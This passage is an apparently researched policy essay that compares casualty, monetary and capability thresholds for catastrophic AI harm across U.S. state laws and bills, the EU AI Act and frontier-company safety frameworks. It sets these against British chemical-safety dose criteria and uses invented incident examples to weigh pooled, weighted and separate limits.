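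When OpenAI (2026) announced the second framework, it described the first as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the company has two thresholds. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times as high as the newer one for people and 200 times as high for money.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no casualty threshold. In version 3.4, in effect since July, catastrophic risk refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. A footnote about new chemical and biological weapons comes closest to giving a number, by referring to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed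 millions of people. An attack could therefore far exceed California's threshold and still be much less severe than the events in this footnote.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe risks" from powerful models. Like Anthropic, the company bases its thresholds on model capabilities rather than the number of people hurt.

| Law or framework | Outcome counted | Deaths and injuries pooled? | People | Money alternative | Probability | What crossing the line leads to |
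|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | death or serious injury | yes | more than 50 | over $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" | published framework; incident reports in 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | death or serious injury | yes | more than 50 | over $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" | published framework; incident reports in 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | death or serious injury | yes | more than 50 | over $1 billion | "foreseeable and material"; weighed against benefits | incident reports in 72 hours; possible suspension if imminent |
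| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | death | deaths only | 10 or more | $100 million or more | none; the harm has happened | report in 15 days; possible shutdown |
| EU AI Act and code | death or serious harm to health | yes, but with different deadlines | 1 | no sum; serious harm to property counts | none; the harm has happened | report in 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | death or grave injury | yes | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | no figure | safeguards for the capabilities concerned |
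| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | death | deaths only | more than 50 | $1 billion | estimated, but no limit given | no release unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Anthropic | the most severe harms | no count | none | none | no figure | safeguards and risk reports, by capability |
| Google DeepMind | severe harm | no count | none | none | no figure | safeguards, by capability |

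The alternative thresholds in money imply a rough exchange rate between people and property. California equates $1 billion in damage with 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $20 million per person. The rate is $10 million per death in Lieu's bill and, with the same low readings as before, $100 million per person in OpenAI's older threshold. But nobody adds the two kinds of harm together, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage is below both of California's limits. The French severity classes for chemical accidents have the same weakness.

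### How close is this to a dangerous dose?

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's older framework all resemble HSE's dangerous dose, the exposure that seriously injures some people and kills about 1%. Each puts death and serious injury in a single category, with no further grades above the threshold. Under California's SB 53, an incident with 51 serious injuries and one with 50,000 deaths both count as catastrophic.

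The three invented chlorine releases from earlier show what pooling hides. This example assumes that an AI system materially contributed to each release in a way that every rule covers, and that all the injuries were serious.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Serious injuries | 200 | 120 | 500 |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act: more than 50 dead or seriously injured | over | over | over |
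| AI Kill Switch Act: at least 10 dead | over | over | just over |
| OpenAI's figure of more than 50 fatalities | under | over | under |
| OpenAI's "thousands" dead or gravely injured | under | under | under |

The pooled count doesn't distinguish release A from release B, although B kills five times as many people. OpenAI's fatality figure does distinguish them, but release C, with 500 serious injuries, falls below that figure.

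Despite this resemblance, HSE and the AI laws measure different things. HSE calculates the yearly risk to one hypothetical resident, which is the same however many neighbours there are. The AI laws count the casualties of a whole incident, so someone who is alone when an AI system injures them adds only one to the total.

HSE's limit for large accidents is a closer match to California's line. It says accidents that kill 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years, so it also uses the number 50. But California's line counts injuries as well as deaths, and it sets no frequency. If one developer put the chance of a 50-casualty incident at 1 in 100 a year and another put it at 1 in 100,000, HSE's limit would clearly separate them, while lawyers could argue over whether both risks were "material" under California's law.

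### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes these thresholds as points where specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

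To set a threshold, a company first works out how a model could lead to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then identifies the step the novice can't manage today, and sets the threshold at the ability to supply that step. If testers find that a new model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft.

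OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers for most of its risk categories. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is in Tier 1 if it offers little more help than a search engine, and in Tier 2 if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known threat. Tier 3 includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The tiers are based on how much help a model can give and don't measure how many people an attack would kill.

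Anthropic gives more measurable thresholds for AI research. It would consider one crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progressed as much in one year as it previously would have in two and automation was plausibly a major cause. Neither test involves casualties. Anthropic reasons that automated research could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

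In chemical safety terms, a capability threshold measures hazard rather than risk. It works like the rule that an operator needs consent to keep a large tank of chlorine, however unlikely the tank is to burst. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is even closer to a limit on tank size, because it measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's abilities. A capability threshold is more informative, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different abilities.

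OpenAI's tests measure proxies for the abilities it is worried about. It treats the results as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. Some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold when it couldn't rule that out. HSE is similarly cautious when it takes its toxicity data from the most sensitive species.

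A company can also change what happens at a threshold without moving it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's original policy, which was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

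Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets out a mitigation approach for each. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes the April 2026 version as an improvement that still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. An AI company usually chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are enough, whereas a chemical company in Britain can't choose its own dangerous dose.

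Some legislators also want the law to define models by capability. In a U.S. Senate (2026) bill on testing models before release, Mark Warner defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The drawback is that a developer may not know what a model can do until after testing it, whereas it can count operations during training.

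### Do any schemes grade or weight the harm?

None of these laws or frameworks weights an injury as a fraction of a death, but a few grade incidents in other ways. The European deadlines are shorter for a death than for an injury. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would consider responses ranging from slowing a system down to switching it off, depending on how severe and immediate the danger is. Lieu doesn't say how many casualties would justify each response.

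*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) proposes a scale for harm from AI. An AI incident causes some harm, such as an injury. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or comparable damage to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may not be able to cope using its own resources. The scale grades harm from the first serious injury upwards, whereas California's law does so only once the total passes 50. But the OECD scale still puts one death and 40 deaths in the same class if the community can cope with both.

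OpenAI also uses an internal response plan to assign each safety incident a severity that determines which teams are told about it. The published framework doesn't include the severity scale, so outsiders can't tell whether the company ranks one death above 20 serious injuries.

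## Would a threshold or weights suit tolerance criteria for AI harm?

HSE can work out how often a dangerous dose would reach a particular house because it has four things to go on:

- a physical exposure, such as gas or heat, whose spread an assessor can model;
- evidence that links the size of the exposure to injury and death;
- a site that stays where it is, with people at known distances from it;
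- records of how often tanks burst and pipes break.

The evidence for setting either a threshold or weights is often poor. For AI, some of it may not exist, and what is missing differs between an attack with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack on a hospital or power grid, and psychological harm to a chatbot's users.

### Is there a dose to measure?

Suppose an AI model helps someone release chlorine in a railway station. HSE's toxic loads apply there just as they do near a factory. But an attacker chooses the location, and would probably choose a crowded one, so an assessor could at best estimate how often such an attack might happen somewhere and how many people it would harm.

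A dose threshold suits an infectious agent less well, because people who were nowhere near the release can catch the disease from those who were. The dose at the point of release is then a poor guide to the final number of casualties.

The AI developer's part in either attack comes much earlier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) breaks a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. As an invented example, suppose the five stages after planning have a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. If AI advice raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%, one attempt in 12,500 succeeds instead of one in 50,000. The risk is four times as high, but judging whether it is tolerable also requires knowing how many people will try and how many each attack would harm. The paper points out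 that sophisticated modern attacks provide no record of any of these quantities, so experts cannot check their estimates. HSE's failure rates are rough, but they can be checked against actual vessel failures.

Tests of AI models don't fill this gap. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 improved the scores of people's laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. The trials were small, and doubling a protocol's score doesn't mean that a resulting weapon would kill twice as many people.

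A cyberattack has no dose in the chemical sense. If a hospital loses its computers, treatment may come late and a patient who might have lived may die. In an attack on the grid, the closest thing to a dose is hours without power, but the harm from a six-hour cut depends on the weather and on who has a backup generator. Investigators can instead count the outcome by comparing deaths and injuries with the number expected without the attack.

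Cyberattacks are at least frequent enough to study. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate from early 2026 that puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The leading risk models for cyberattacks also measure harm in money, so an attack that cost a hospital $10 million and led to ten deaths could count as $10 million.

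Psychological harm is the least clear of the three. A chatbot company logs how long each person uses its product, which is better exposure data than HSE gets. But an hour of conversation may comfort one user and harm another, depending on what the chatbot wrote and on the user's state of mind. Hours of use can't be treated as a dose without a curve linking them to injury.

Counting outcomes is hard too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 10,000 of whom would be admitted to hospital in a mental health crisis each year without it. If the chatbot raises that number by 5%, it causes 500 more admissions, but nobody can tell which 500. A statistician might detect the increase by comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots, if such a group exists. A law triggered by more than 50 casualties in a single incident would probably cover none of these admissions,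 because they happen one at a time.

| | Chemical or biological attack | Cyberattack on a hospital or grid | Psychological harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | a real dose for a gas; much less useful for a contagious disease | none, or hours of lost service | hours of use, at best |
| Link to injury | toxic loads for many gases | indirect, through lost treatment or power | no agreed curve |
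| Place and population | the attacker chooses | known once the target is known | known users, no fixed place |
| Frequency | almost no record | many attacks, mostly recorded in money | hard to separate from illness that would have happened anyway |

### Three incidents under four rules

A regulator who can't use a dose can still set a limit on casualties. The following three incidents are invented, and an AI system played a material part in each. Incident A kills 45 people and injures nobody. Incident B seriously injures 60 and kills nobody. Incident C kills 10 and seriously injures 300.

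The first limit in the table is California's. The others are invented, and set lower because none of the three would exceed a limit of 50 on deaths or on weighted harm.

| Rule | A | B | C | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: more than 50 dead or seriously injured | 45 | 60 | 310 | B and C |
| Deaths only: more than 20 | 45 | 0 | 10 | A |
| Weighted, serious injury at 0.1: more than 20 | 45 | 6 | 40 | A and C |
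| Separate: more than 20 deaths, or more than 100 serious injuries | 45 deaths | 60 injuries | 10 deaths, 300 injuries | A and C |

Pooling ranks B above A because it in effect gives a serious injury a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, A ranks far above B. B would overtake A only at a weight above 0.75, which few people would defend. The order of A and C is much less secure, because C moves ahead once the weight passes about 0.12.

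These differences affect which safeguards a developer would choose. Suppose it can afford only one of two. The first would cut the deaths in A from 45 to 15, and the second would cut the injuries in B from 60 to 50. Under the pooled rule, A is already within the limit, so saving 30 lives would not help the developer comply, whereas preventing ten injuries would bring B within the limit. Under each of the other rules, the developer would choose the first safeguard, and B would need no work.

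For C, the pooled rule requires 260 fewer casualties, and turning all ten deaths into serious injuries would not count towards that reduction. Under the deaths-only rule, a developer could leave C unchanged, despite its 300 injuries. Under weighting, the developer would have to cut the score by 20, either by preventing 200 injuries or by preventing all ten deaths and 100 injuries. Separate limits would require 200 fewer injuries but give no reason to prevent the deaths, since ten is within the allowance.

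None of these rules accounts for how likely the incidents are. Suppose the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 for A, 1 in 100 for B and 1 in 2,000 for C. At a weight of 0.1, the expected harm is 0.0045 fatality equivalents a year from A, 0.06 from B and 0.02 from C. B, the mildest incident, becomes the first priority, as it does at any weight above about 0.011. A developer in this position could waste a lot of time arguing about whether to count a serious injury as a tenth or a fifth of a death, when B comes first either way.

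### What researchers propose

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early attempt to bring likelihood into AI limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They proposed risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a company might decide not to release a model if doing so would raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because AI risk estimates were so unreliable. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and to let risk estimates inform release decisions but not determine them.

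Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could divide risks by type of harm, such as deaths, injuries and economic damage, and perhaps again by cause. Each limit then has to be stricter, because it covers only part of the total. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The industry replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the 90 in a million that the three added up to. A regulator who set a separate limit for each of ten AI dangers, but set every one at the level meant for the total, might tolerate ten times the intended risk.

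They also want companies to state increases in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. This is hard to do for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues sketch a future limit that would apply if AI made a successful attack, say, twice as likely. This limit is a ratio, and doubling a chance of 1 in 50,000 matters much less than doubling a chance of 1 in 50. But when nobody knows the starting chance, a ratio may be all that experts can estimate.

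Other industries offer little guidance on how low the probability should be, because their limits vary so widely that an AI company could easily find a lenient precedent. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

AI experts seem to agree more on the form of the limits than on the numbers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question. Support for separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, averaged 1.22. Support for a single threshold for unacceptable risk averaged −0.67, and support for automatically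 blocking a release when a risk threshold is crossed averaged exactly 0.

The experts also supported a middle zone, with an average of 0.90. In this zone, a company whose risk was below the unacceptable level would have to keep reducing it until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This requirement would give the developer a reason to prevent the ten deaths in incident C even though they are within the limit.

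More recent work has focused on producing the estimates that such limits need. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broad bands for likelihood and severity, each covering roughly a factor of ten, because they think the evidence can't support exact figures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standard severity scales covering loss of life, property damage and economic disruption. Bands lose detail that sometimes isn't worth having. If one severity band ran from 10 to 100 fatality equivalents, incidents A and C would both be in it, and nobody would need to decide whether 45 was really worse than 40.

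Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim to estimate risk as a number with a range around it. They split an attack into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask specialists how likely each step is to succeed if the attacker has an AI model that can solve a given test problem. A simulation combines the answers into a statement such as "90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". As a check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities shown to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though it involved only one expert. A single risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work.

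A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, one of the tools Murray and colleagues use. These are diagrams of linked events in which new evidence about one event changes the estimated chances of the others.

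Company practice lags behind either approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, scored one of them 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because its framework referred to "severe harm" without defining it or giving a probability.

### The case for weights

Money and specialists' time are limited, so a developer must choose which danger to work on first. Koessler and colleagues argue that common units, such as expected deaths or dollars, help a developer divide its safety effort consistently. Without them, it may spend heavily on one danger and neglect another that is just as serious.

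Anterola and colleagues avoid weighting by counting cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They note that one could be converted to the other using the money value governments put on preventing a death, but they prefer not to add a "contestable conversion parameter". This is reasonable while they are studying each danger separately. But a company that has to share one budget between the two can't avoid the conversion. If it spends $5 million to prevent an expected $20 million of damage instead of one expected death, it has in effect decided that the damage matters more. Stating the weight it uses would at least let outsiders object to that decision.

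*AI Harmonics* (2025) instead ranks harms by severity, without relying on a numerical weight for each. A ranking is easier to agree on than weights, since nearly everyone thinks death is worse than a serious injury. But a ranking can't settle the choice between A and C, because the fact that one death is worse than one injury doesn't determine whether 45 deaths are worse than 10 deaths and 300 injuries.

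### The case against weights

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when organisations use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. This is a serious objection to weights, because those are their main uses. For example, a total of 40 fatality equivalents looks like a measurement even if someone guessed the number of injuries and a committee chose the weight.

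The best reply is to repeat the calculation with several weights and publish all the results. In the example with probabilities, B came first at any weight above about 0.011, so uncertainty about the weight hardly matters. If the order changes between weights of 0.1 and 0.12, as it does for A and C without probabilities, the company should treat the two as equal and choose on other grounds. Repeating the calculation doesn't help with errors in the forecast, but an unweighted forecast of deaths has those errors too.

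Minor harms such as sore eyes can outweigh deaths in a weighted total. AI makes this problem much worse because a popular product can affect far more people than live near any factory. If a chatbot mildly upsets 100 million users and each case is weighted at 0.00001 of a death, the total is 1,000 fatality equivalents. A developer who took this figure literally would work on the chatbot's tone before preventing an attack that might kill 900 people.

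Making the weight even smaller would mean choosing it to get the answer one wants. It seems better to leave mild harms out of the total and report them separately. That requires a boundary between mild and serious harm, and people will disagree about cases near it, but misclassifying those cases would do less damage than adding 100 million cases of annoyance to a count of deaths.

Weighted totals also allow one danger to offset another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a higher risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. Under a weighted limit, an AI company could reduce online fraud and use that reduction to justify releasing a model that helps with biological weapons, though less fraud would do little for the people at risk from the weapon. Ziosi and colleagues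 leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable, but a risk this severe surely should.

### Stopping a release and ranking safety work

The arguments for weights are mostly about ranking what to work on next, while the arguments against them are strongest when a total is used to decide whether a company may release a model. Murray and colleagues list both uses for their risk models, along with deciding which risks to study further, but ranking and release decisions require different things from an estimate.

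As with chlorine releases, a ranking can be right despite errors that would make a fixed limit unreliable. Koessler and colleagues note that estimates can guide safety spending without any threshold. Comparisons across fields are an exception, because the errors may differ. If an estimate for cyberattacks were three times too high and one for biological weapons a hundred times too low, a ranking of the two could be wrong.

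A limit also gives companies a motive to argue about the inputs. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the worry that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold averaged 1.44. Weights would give companies another number to argue about. If a company persuaded its regulator to lower the weight of a serious injury from 0.1 to 0.03, incident C's weighted total would fall from 40 to 19, below the limit of 20, with the same number of injuries. Once the regulator has set separate limits, there is no weight to adjust, although a company could still dispute which injuries count as serious.

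The survey's most strongly supported statement, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. The cyber proposal from Anterola and colleagues shows how this can work. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions. If the world's existing cyber damage is at the bottom of its plausible range, the figure falls to about $14 billion. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, so most of it is many small losses rather than one catastrophe.

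Anterola and colleagues base their limit on a test rather than on this figure. They would require extra safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed computing budget and a fixed number of attempts. No model before 2026 had managed it. Then GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An outside laboratory can repeat the test without agreeing on what a stolen dollar or an injured patient is worth. A model that passed the test could still be released, depending on a fuller assessment of the risks and safeguards.

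There is no equivalent test for biological weapons yet. Existing tests are too easy for current models, cover only part of an attack, or belong to a single company. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a usable limit of this kind.

The difference between ranking systems and deciding when to stop one is clearest for psychological harm. A company could give a new version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how many in each half later needed urgent help. If it could obtain those figures, they would show which version was safer, without a dose, a weight or an agreed list of symptoms. But everyone in the trial would be using a chatbot, so the company wouldn't know how much harm the safer version does, and a regulator couldn't compare that harm with a fixed limit.
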